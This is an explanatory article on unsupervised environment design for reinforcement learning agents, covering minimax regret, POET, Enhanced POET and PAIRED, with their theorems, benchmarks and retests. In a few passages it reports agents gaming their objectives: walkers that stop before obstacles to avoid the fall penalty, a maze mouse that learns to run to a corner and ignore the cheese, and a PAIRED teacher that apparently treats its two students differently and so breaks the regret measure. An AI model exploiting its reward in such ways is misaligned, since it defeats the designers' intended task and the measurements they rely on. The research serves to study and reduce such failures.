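# Unsupervised environment design for making agents robust to their own failures

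## What does it mean to train an agent on the environments where it fails?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training reinforcement learning agents. A human designer supplies a space of possible environments, and an automatic process, called the teacher, chooses which of them the agent, called the student, trains in, based on how the student is doing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and gave the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in countless arrangements, and a developer who tried to list every awkward one would take a long time and still miss some. Most UED methods steer training towards environments where the student does badly, so that the finished agent has fewer weaknesses. Training can also create weaknesses,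 though, and much of the evidence on UED concerns whether it reduces the total number or only replaces old weaknesses with new ones.

### Levels and level spaces

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

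The standard example in this field is a maze. Dennis and colleagues used a grid of 13 by 13 cells inside a border, with a goal and up to 50 blocks of wall. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal, and a larger one for reaching it sooner. It sees only a small patch of cells around itself, so the problem is partially observable and the agent has to rely on memory. Such a problem is formally modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of the states, the actions and observations, the rule by which states change, the reward and the discount factor.

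UED needs a model that leaves some details of the environment open. Dennis and colleagues proposed the underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, which adds a set Θ of free parameters. In the maze, one setting θ gives the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point. Fixing θ turns the UPOMDP into an ordinary POMDP, called a level, and the level space is the set of all levels that the free parameters can produce. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) notes that the standard model leaves θ out of the agent's observations because it is meant for studying how a policy copes with unfamiliar levels without further training.

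Even this small maze has more than 10⁴⁷ layouts with exactly 50 blocks, so training on all of them is infeasible. *PACE* (2026), a recent UED method, starts from the same problem. The agent can train on only a small subset of the possible levels, so there has to be some way of choosing them.

Level spaces can also describe physical terrain. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots on terrain controlled by eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width. They chose the ranges to suit one of their robots, so that a random level would not be trivial for it and would usually be possible. These human choices limit which weaknesses any teacher can find. For instance, no setting of the eight numbers produces a moving obstacle, so no teacher using them can expose a robot's weakness to one.

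### The training loop, and how it differs from testing

Training starts from a random policy. The teacher proposes levels based on that policy, the student trains on them, and the teacher then chooses new levels for the updated policy. This repeats until the policy stops improving or the computing budget runs out. In the robot benchmark, each training round puts 32 copies of the robot on each of 256 levels for one episode and updates the policy every 20 steps. An adaptive teacher then uses the results to choose the next levels. A run has between 120 and 400 rounds.

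People who test finished agents also search for failures, but they do not train the agent on them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, which probes a pre-trained agent in a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball, then repeatedly alters stored scenarios and keeps those in which the agent falls furthest behind a reference policy. This produces a varied catalogue of the agent's weaknesses. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for failures with fewer simulator runs. It learns from an agent's training log to simulate how an episode will unfold, and uses this to predict which configurations will end in failure. Given 50 simulator runs, its best variants found on average 14.5 previously unrecorded failures of a parking agent, 21.5 of a humanoid and 12.2 of a self-driving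 car. Xu and colleagues suggest that these failures could support retraining, but they did not try it.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) goes beyond cataloguing failures by using them to design training environments. It uses a language model to propose measurable features that might explain why a pre-trained navigation policy succeeds in some episodes and fails in others. The method keeps a feature only if, among other checks, the policy's success rate differs enough between episodes with low and high values of that feature. The remaining features then guide the generation of new environments.

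A list of the levels a student fails stays accurate only while the student's policy is fixed. After each round of training, the student may solve some of the listed levels and fail levels it used to solve. A UED teacher therefore has to keep searching, and the failures it finds early are a poor guide to those that remain at the end of training.

### Three rules for choosing levels

Every teacher needs a rule for choosing which levels to train the agent on. Dennis and colleagues noticed that the common rules match older rules from decision theory for making choices when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are unknown.

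Domain randomisation draws levels at random, regardless of how the student performs on them. In its simplest form, every level is equally likely. This corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Laplace, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there are no grounds for favouring one. The student then maximises its average return. In mazes, randomly scattered blocks seldom form anything like a corridor, so the student gets little practice at real mazes. Averaging also hides rare failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner and ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 of average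 return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum can produce this behaviour.

A second kind of teacher looks for the level on which the student's return is lowest. The matching decision rule is Wald's maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad; UED papers usually call the method minimax training. In the maze, the teacher can most reliably keep the return low by walling off the goal, but a student can learn nothing from a maze without a solution. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated one-legged hopper, where the teacher applied disruptive forces to the joints. Once the teacher could use its full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the rule can also go wrong without impossible levels, when the best achievable return on some levels is low.

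The third rule replaces return with regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the return that the student gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U is the expected return, π is the student's policy and π\* is the best policy for level θ. The teacher looks for the level with the largest regret, while the student tries to make that largest regret as small as possible. This is minimax regret, which Savage proposed as a decision rule. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, as Jiang notes, because even the best policy gets nothing there, so the teacher no longer gains anything by walling off the goal. The mouse's rare mazes now have the most regret, so the teacher will keep moving the cheese out of the corner until the mouse follows it.

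*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a game between a student and a teacher. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Under certain conditions on the reward, a student at such an equilibrium solves every solvable level. However, actual training may not reach an equilibrium, and the best return on a level is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret.

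A small made-up example separates the three rules. Two policies, X and Y, face three levels, the last of which is unsolvable.

| | Best return | Return of X | Regret of X | Return of Y | Regret of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Level 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average return | | 0.50 | | 0.47 | |
| Lowest return | | 0 | | 0 | |
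| Largest regret | | | 0.5 | | 0.3 |

X has the higher average return. Both policies have the same lowest return, 0 on level 3, so a teacher that picks the level with the lowest return will send either student to level 3 forever. Y is better by minimax regret, and a teacher that picks the level with the highest regret would train X on level 2, where a higher return is possible. Jiang finds a similar disagreement in the case of an ice cream vendor who must order stock without knowing the weather. The vendor should place a medium order to maximise the average, but a large one to minimise the maximum regret.

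Compared with X, Y gains 0.2 on level 2 but loses 0.3 on level 1, so the largest single shortfall falls while the total shortfall rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A method can therefore fully meet the minimax regret objective and still make the agent worse on levels it used to handle well.

### Counting what is left

A residual failure is a solvable level that the student still fails after training. Level 3 is unsolvable, so it can never be a residual failure. Returns vary by degree, so the number of residual failures also depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.6, X fails level 2 and Y fails neither of the solvable levels. With a pass mark of 0.8, Y fails both. In a maze, a path-finding algorithm can easily check whether a level is solvable. Rough terrain has no such check. A level is solvable if another robot controller has crossed it, but a level that none has crossed may or may not be solvable.

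One can measure the effect of training by running the student on the same levels before and after. Failures that occur only before training are fixed, those that occur both times are persisting, and those that occur only afterwards are new. Training has reduced failures on those levels if it fixed more than it added. Relocation means that training removes some failures while others appear elsewhere, which can happen even when the total falls. A modest fall in the failure rate may mean that training fixed a few failures and added none, or that it fixed many and added almost as many.

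Xu and colleagues provide real counts of this kind from a check of their data. They took configurations that three agents had met during training, when each pass or fail was recorded, and ran them again on the finished agents. The persisting counts below are approximate, calculated by subtraction from the published failure rates.

| Agent | Configurations | Fixed | Persisting | New | Failure rate |
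|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | about 45 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | about 300 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar (self-driving) | 5,162 | 227 | about 370 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

For the parking agent, the fixed failures clearly outnumber the new ones. The humanoid's failure rate hardly changes, but more than half of its final failures are on configurations it had once passed. The table doesn't support conclusions about UED teachers, because these agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rather than UED and the "before" results come from many different moments in training. Some of the persisting failures may also be on configurations that no policy could pass.

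Chance is a more serious problem, because each configuration has only one run before and one after. If every starting position of the humanoid carried the same 7% risk of a fall, two runs of an unchanged agent would disagree on about 13% of them, which is more than the 7.9% that changed in the re-run. Xu and colleagues could predict the falls much better than chance, so the starting positions must differ in risk. Chance therefore probably explains less than this calculation allows, but single runs are not enough to tell how much less.

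To compare two training methods, Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 episodes per level for each method and count the levels on which each does better. They then compare the average gap with the gap that two identical policies would show through sampling luck alone. The same procedure would work equally well for comparing one agent before and after training.

Repeated runs do not reveal failures on untested levels. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) mapped where trained agents fail, using up to 100,000 test cases for each agent. Some failures formed solid blocks, which appeared in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms, while others were isolated points. A few hundred fixed test levels would probably hit a large block but could easily miss most of the isolated points. A before-and-after comparison on those levels might therefore show fewer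 failures even if new ones had appeared between the tested levels.

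## How does POET grow environments and agents together?

The training loop in the previous section has a single student, while POET trains a population of agents and gives each one its own level. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a year before UED was named. They wanted a process that keeps inventing and solving problems as long as there is computing power to run it, rather than a single robust agent. POET still belongs in the history of UED because it chooses levels according to how well the agents do on them.

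### The walker

The test bed was a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course from left to right. A small neural network controls its four joints, using 10 rangefinder readings and 14 measurements of the body's position and motion. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and using torque, and loses 100 points if it falls, which also ends the episode. It solves a level by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

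A few numbers describe each terrain: the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A random seed then determines the exact layout. POET stores the seed, so a pair always trains on the same course.

### One round of POET

POET starts with one pair, a flat level and an agent with random weights. It then repeatedly creates levels, trains each agent on its own level, and tests agents on each other's levels.

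POET creates new levels by mutating existing ones. A level may reproduce once its agent scores at least 200 on it, which usually means the agent can reach the end. POET copies the level, shifts some of its parameters up or down by a small step (0.2 for stump height, 0.4 for gap width) and draws a new seed. It creates up to 512 of these child levels at a time, each with a copy of its parent's agent.

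POET runs the copied agent on each child environment and keeps the child only if the agent scores between 50 and 300. This filter, called the minimal criterion, removes environments that look too hard for the agent to make progress on or too easy to teach it anything.

The next step ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's terrain numbers and those of the five most similar levels, past or present:

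N(E) = ⅕ Σⱼ ‖e(E) − e(Eⱼ)‖

Here e(E) is the list of numbers for level E, and E₁ to E₅ are its nearest neighbours. POET goes down the ranking and tries all current agents on each child. It pairs the child with the best agent and then applies the minimal criterion again, because a level that was hard for the parent's agent may be trivial for another. It stops after admitting a set number of children. If the population is then too large, POET removes the oldest pairs.

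| Score | What it decides |
|---|---|
| 50 | Lowest score at which a new level can enter |
| 200 | Score an agent needs before its level can reproduce |
| 230 | Score an agent needs to solve a level |
| 300 | Highest score at which a new level can enter |

The upper limit for entry is higher than the mark for success, so POET can admit levels that an agent already solves.

Each agent trains on its own level by evolution strategies, a method that tries out random changes to the network's weights θ:

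θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

The algorithm makes n = 512 variants of the agent by adding random noise εᵢ of size σ to its weights, runs each variant on the level to get its score E, and moves the agent's weights towards the variants that scored well. The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Another reinforcement learning algorithm could replace this one without changing the rest of POET.

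POET also attempts transfers at regular intervals. It tests every agent on every other agent's level, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates beats the level's current agent, a copy of the candidate replaces that agent. In one case, an agent had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees. At iteration 400, POET created a child of its level with small stumps, where a copy of the agent eventually learned to stand up and jump. That agent transferred back to the flat ground at iteration 1,175 and scored 349 after more training, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after 3,000 iterations without a transfer.

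### Could simpler training solve the same terrain?

Wang and colleagues tried other ways to solve terrains that POET had created and solved, first by training new agents directly on them. In five attempts of up to 16,000 training steps each, the best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The best scores were 24.0 on a steep staircase and 19.2 on a mixed course of gaps and stumps. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

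They then tried a hand-made curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards a target terrain, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. It had as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors. The targets were 18 terrains from three POET runs, with five attempts at each. A terrain's grade depended on how many of three thresholds it reached: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6.0 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. Reaching one made it "challenging", two "very challenging", and all three "extremely challenging". Agents trained this way often solved the challenging terrains but failed on the harder ones.

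Transfer also mattered. In three further runs with transfer switched off, POET solved no extremely challenging terrains, and the terrains it did solve covered less of the level space.

The comparison with the curriculum favours POET in two ways. Every target came from the terrains POET had solved, so its success rate on them was guaranteed to be 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often POET would solve a hard terrain chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching one. The matched budget also counts only one line of descent, while a full run trains 20 pairs at once. Switching off transfer is a cleaner test because it changes only one part of the method, although the result comes from only three runs.

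### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET could build terrain only from a fixed list of obstacles, and it measured novelty with the same list, so every new domain would have needed its own hand-made measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the method of building terrain and the measure of novelty.

The terrain now comes from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations change the network's weights and add nodes and connections, so early terrains are flat or gently sloping and later ones can take almost any shape.

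The new measure of novelty compares how the agents rank on different levels. POET runs all current and archived agents on each level, clips very low and very high scores, and converts the scores to ranks scaled between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. Suppose three agents score 280, 200 and 120 on one level and 250, 180 and 90 on another. The distance is zero because the agents rank in the same order, however different the two terrains look. If they score 60, 150 and 290 on a third level, the order is reversed and the distance is √2, the largest possible with three agents. A level therefore counts as novel if it favours different skills. On the original terrain, POET needed 82.4% more training steps with the new measure than with the hand-made one to produce equally hard and varied levels, but the new measure requires no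 knowledge of the domain.

Enhanced POET also made transfers harder. An agent from another level now replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of that agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the new level. This cut the share of transfer attempts that succeeded from about 50% to 22%, and POET reached terrain of the same difficulty with 79.7% of the computation needed under the old rule. Many of the original transfers probably came from lucky runs rather than real improvements.

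Wang and colleagues compared the two versions by counting the levels that passed the minimal criterion against every agent so far and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations as new obstacle combinations became scarce. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000 iterations. The two versions differ in both terrain and algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Enhanced POET's richer terrain is still limited to obstacle courses, and later systems are designed to remove that limit by having language models write environments as code.

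The 2020 experiments again compared POET with simpler training methods, using 15 terrains, one each from the early, middle and late parts of five POET runs. Direct training used either evolution strategies or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A new hand-made curriculum started with flat ground and raised it in 2% steps towards the target terrain's full height. Across 300 runs, these methods could solve early terrains but did much worse than POET on late ones, and direct training solved none of those. The failures in the 2019 experiments were therefore not just due to evolution strategies.

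### The same method in a game

*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of POET for a maze game in which the player must avoid or kill monsters and carry a key to a door. Mutation produces many mazes with no solution, so score limits would not be enough. The minimal criterion in this version rejects a level as too easy if a player making random moves wins, and as too hard if a planning program cannot win.

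Removing this criterion made most of the levels alike. The share of levels solved fell from 83–90% to 61% in the version with one door, and from 29% to 10% in the version with several doors. Some of the unfiltered levels may have been impossible, which would explain part of the drop. Each version also had only one run without the criterion.

Most transfers in the game were between similar levels. Yet in the runs with the criterion, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels had received an agent from a different type of level. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such transfers are crucial. The figures are consistent with that view but do not prove it, because no run blocked only the transfers between different types of level.

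### Specialists instead of one general agent

POET draws on quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms that collect many different solutions, each good in its own niche. These algorithms also test solutions from one niche in others, and POET's transfers come from this practice. Quality-diversity search works on a fixed set of problems, while POET also invents new ones. It shares this idea with minimal criterion coevolution, a 2017 method that evolved mazes alongside agents that solved them. That method did not train agents further on mazes they had already solved.

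Given this ancestry, we would expect POET to produce a collection of specialists. In 2020, Wang and colleagues took 80 agents from one run and tested each on all 80 of the levels paired with them. Each agent solved its own level, but none solved all or most of the others. Agents did poorly on levels much newer than their own, as expected, and had only limited success on older ones. Some of those older levels came from other branches of the family tree, so the result does not show how much of the failure on them came from skills the agents had lost and how much from skills they had never learned. Dharna and colleagues likewise found no agent that could solve every level of their game.

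Because POET keeps each level's seed, an agent could specialise even further, learning one particular layout instead of how to handle, say, wide gaps in general. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, warn of this kind of overfitting and argue that POET's agents should not be expected to cope with the full range of levels. They accept that a specialist may solve terrain that no generalist can.

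POET has solved a level when at least one agent in the population can cross it. The population as a whole fails on fewer levels as the run continues, but any single agent still fails on many of the levels that others have solved. Anyone using the population on unfamiliar ground would need a way to pick the right agent. One advantage of keeping the agents separate is that training one cannot damage the skills of another.

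Training so many agents takes a lot of computation. Each main POET run in 2019 took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. An Enhanced POET run, with 40 pairs and 60,000 iterations, took about 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, point out that if the aim is one good agent, any training that does not help the best agent is wasted. Jiang reports that ACCEL, a later method that trains a single student, reached terrain of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps.

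### Thresholds instead of regret

The minimal criterion uses only the agent's score, not the best score possible on the level, so it can reject levels on which the agent has a lot to learn. The kneeling walker scored 309 on flat ground where a better gait scored 349, so its regret there was at least 40 points, yet POET would reject a new level with that score as too easy. An agent that freezes in front of a gap scores well under 50, and POET would reject that level as too hard whether the gap is impossible to cross or needs a skill the agent lacks. If the gap is crossable, POET can return to it only when a later mutation produces a similar level and a better agent is available.

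The limits also depend on the task. When Song and Schneider ran POET on other simulated machines, they had to choose new limits from the shape of the training curves. They chose 100 to 250 for a lunar lander and 1,000 to 2,000 for two robots with legs.

Researchers disagree about whether POET is a minimax method. Dennis and colleagues describe its level generators as minimax adversaries and criticise its hand-set threshold and the computation it uses on levels it then discards. They add that the POET experiments did not test whether training on generated levels helps agents on new ones. Dharna and colleagues reply that POET is not minimax because its minimal criterion only requires a level to be hard enough, and POET does not search for the hardest. The 2019 paper supports both readings. In its detailed algorithm, POET admits the most novel of the suitable child levels, but in its description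 of the experiments, POET admits those with the lowest scores when there are too many.

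## How does PAIRED reward a teacher for finding solvable failures?

POET's score limits do not distinguish an impossible gap from a difficult one. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper that named UED, separates the two by having a second agent try each level. If that agent succeeds where the student fails, the level must be solvable, and the student has something to learn from it.

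### Three learners and one score

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The teacher, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, builds levels. The protagonist is the student the designer eventually wants to use. The antagonist is a second student that trains on the same levels and stands in for the unknown best policy.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
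2. Both students play several episodes on it.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret by comparing the two students' returns.
4. A reinforcement learning update adjusts all three networks. The teacher and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

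Estimated regret = max U(antagonist) − mean U(protagonist)

To build a maze, the teacher places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one per step. It gets no reward until the maze is complete and both students have played it.

The students can also train on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, while the teacher still trains on regret. When Dennis and colleagues tried both versions, students trained on ordinary reward solved longer mazes than those trained on regret, possibly because the regret signal depends on the other student's luck. The agents in their main transfer tests trained on regret.

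### Why the easiest unsolved level pays most

In these mazes, a student that reaches the goal after M steps earns 1 − 0.9 · M/T, where T is the maximum number of steps. A student that never reaches it earns 0. The following made-up cases use T = 250.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, both students need 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
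| Short, only the antagonist solves it, in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Long, only the antagonist solves it, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Long and solvable, but both students fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher gets no reward for walling off the goal, and it gets more for the short unsolved maze than for the long one. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain this in *PAIRED* by imagining a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails everywhere. Regret then equals the best possible score, which is higher on easier levels. Without the bonus for speed, the teacher would get the same reward for both unsolved mazes. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, regret there falls to zero and the long maze becomes the better choice, so the difficulty rises as the protagonist improves.

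Comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average also helps when the students are equally good. Suppose each solves a 25-step maze half the time and plays four episodes. The antagonist has a 15 in 16 chance of solving it at least once, so its expected best return is about 0.85, while the protagonist's average is about 0.46. The estimated regret is about 0.40, close to the true regret of 0.46. Comparing the two averages would give zero, even though both students still fail half the time.

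### What the theorems assume

The first theorem of Dennis and colleagues describes what minimax regret would choose if one could compute it exactly. Suppose that every successful episode gives a return between S_min and S_max, and every failure gives one between F_min and F_max. The gap between success and failure has to be wider than either range:

S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max

F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max

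Suppose also that some single policy succeeds on every solvable level. Then any minimax regret policy does too. The policy that always succeeds has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, because its return and the best possible return always lie in the same range. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so it can't be the one that minimizes the maximum regret.

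Maximizing average return can favor a policy that fails on some levels over one that succeeds on all of them. In an example from the paper, a return of at least 75 counts as success. One policy gets 75 on all five levels, while five specialists each get 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. With equally frequent levels, each specialist averages 80, which beats the steady policy's 75. Changing how often each level appears doesn't reverse this, because at least one specialist will always average 80 or more. The steady policy has a much lower maximum regret, 25 against 100 for each specialist.

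The maze reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. Successful rewards run from 0.1 to almost 1, a range of about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the lowest successful reward is only 0.1. A careful policy might solve every maze but take 150 steps in one where 25 would do, for a regret of 0.45. A faster policy might take 50 steps in that maze, for a regret of 0.09, but fail a maze whose shortest solution takes 225 steps, for a regret of 0.19. If these are their largest regrets, minimax regret selects the faster policy, even though it leaves a solvable maze unsolved. A smaller speed bonus, such as 1 − 0.4 · M/T without discounting, would meet the conditions and still give higher rewards in short mazes.

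The second theorem shows that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three learners are at a Nash equilibrium and the teacher and antagonist could not gain even by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as one player, who picks both a level and a policy to play on it. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst possible loss. That loss is its largest regret, because the combined player can pick the best policy for any level.

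An ordinary Nash equilibrium would not guarantee that the protagonist learns to solve every solvable maze. Suppose neither student can use a key, and the teacher builds only mazes without locked doors, which both students solve equally well. If the teacher alone switches to a maze that needs a key, both students fail and the regret estimate stays at zero. If the antagonist alone learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because no maze requires one. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody benefits from changing alone, even though the protagonist fails every maze that needs a key.

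For equilibria like this one, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. If it did worse on some level, the teacher could choose that level, and the protagonist could respond by copying the antagonist.

The same copying argument shows how demanding the second theorem is. If the three learners choose their strategies independently, the protagonist can always reduce the expected gap to zero by copying the antagonist. If the teacher and antagonist cannot raise the gap above zero even by working together, the protagonist must be optimal on every level. No policy can be optimal on every maze when the agent sees only a small patch at a time, because the best policy for a particular maze walks straight to the goal, while a general policy has to search for it. An equilibrium of the required kind would need an antagonist that knows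 which maze the teacher has picked, but PAIRED's antagonist sees only the same small patch as the protagonist.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In their maze runs, the teacher's reward fell as the protagonist adapted to the teacher's levels and rose again when the teacher found new differences between the students.

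### The maze results and a retest

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents, without further training, on hand-designed mazes. Two of the hardest were Labyrinth, a spiral, and Maze, which has dead ends that force the agent to backtrack. Each percentage below comes from 50 trials, 10 for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
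| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was the only method to solve Maze at all, but its agents still failed most trials in both mazes. Trials from the same run share one policy, so the 50 trials provide less information than 50 independent trials would.

Dennis and colleagues also tried two versions without a fixed antagonist. One used a population of agents, and in the other the antagonist was whichever of two students did better on a level. Both still beat minimax and domain randomisation on the hard mazes but did worse than standard PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues suggest this is because the teacher and a changing antagonist cannot coordinate.

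Jiang and colleagues report that when PAIRED originally outperformed domain randomisation, the baseline placed 25 blocks while PAIRED's teacher could place up to 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation, whose agents solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps. Random mazes with 50 blocks apparently contain enough structure for agents to learn navigation.

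With 25 blocks for every method, the average score (from 0 to 1) over eight test mazes and ten runs per method was 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for minimax. The agents trained for 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion in the original PAIRED experiments, so PAIRED might have narrowed the gap with more training. In another retest, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* found PAIRED about level with domain randomisation in standard mazes.

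### The hopper

The evidence that PAIRED beats minimax training is stronger. In the hopper experiment, the torques the teacher could apply rose from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength over 300 iterations. At full strength, the minimax teacher made the task impossible, but PAIRED's teacher kept it feasible because torques that stop both students produce no regret. The PAIRED hopper also coped better when Dennis and colleagues changed its mass and the friction. They compared it only with minimax, so the experiment gives no evidence that PAIRED beats random torques.

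Both students received the same torques, and the teacher chose them without seeing the hopper's state. These restrictions matter because the gap between the students' returns measures regret only if both face the same level. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED for robot control, in which the teacher altered the resistance of a joint during the episode. The teacher seemed to tell the two students apart, pushing harder against the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap then no longer measured regret, and training did not work. Nobody established how the teacher recognised the students, though they may have moved through different states.

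### Failures that both students share

Even on identical levels, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist will also struggle at first with settings that are hard but feasible. If both policies fail, the antagonist gets no useful training signal and the estimated regret is zero, so the teacher receives the same reward as for an impossible level.

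*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested a case much like the keys above. Its random mazes include a key and a locked door, but few require the agent to use the key. Agents trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly on hand-designed mazes that required it. The paper's explanation is that the antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist, so it was also unlikely to know how to use a key, and the teacher had little reason to build such mazes.

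A falling regret estimate may therefore mean either that the protagonist has fixed its failures or that its remaining failures are on levels that the antagonist also fails. Telling these cases apart requires test levels that are known, independently of the antagonist, to be solvable.

### The collapse in CarRacing

PAIRED can also break down when the antagonist is competent. Jiang and colleagues trained agents in CarRacing, a game in which an agent drives around a closed track using images from above. The teacher shaped each track by choosing 12 control points. After 5 million training steps, they tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The PAIRED agents averaged a return of 19, compared with 341 for domain randomisation, and could no longer drive even the simpler tracks of the original game. REPAIRED, a version that also replays stored levels, averaged 293.

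The teacher had found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) traced this failure over training in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but at 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

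The preference for easy levels explains why the teacher did not move on. Suppose the antagonist scores 900 on a round track and the protagonist scores 100, for a gap of 800. On a harder track, they might score 600 and 50, for a gap of 550. The teacher gets more reward from the round track as long as the protagonist keeps failing it. The curriculum that Jaques and Dennis describe depends on the protagonist learning from each level it is given. Here, the teacher had correctly found a solvable failure, but further training on it did not fix it.

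### Entropy bonuses and copying the antagonist

Mediratta and colleagues found another problem with the teacher. A maze teacher makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, and the students change while it learns. In their experiments, the teacher narrowed its choices too early to a small set of designs, and its mazes ended up with few walls.

Their first repair was an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. They gave it to the teacher and both students. Their second repair was behaviour cloning, which trains one student to imitate another. At regular intervals, they added a penalty to the protagonist's PPO loss:

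Loss = PPO loss + c · KL(π_A ‖ π_P)

The KL divergence measures how much the protagonist's action probabilities, π_P, differ from the antagonist's, π_A, and c sets the weight of the penalty. Only the protagonist imitates the other agent in one-way cloning, while both agents imitate each other in two-way cloning.

The table gives the average return on the 20 Formula One circuits over ten runs, and the average share of attempts solved in 12 test mazes over five runs. The two maze columns differ in how many blocks the teacher could place during training.

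| Method | Circuits | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With one-way cloning and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
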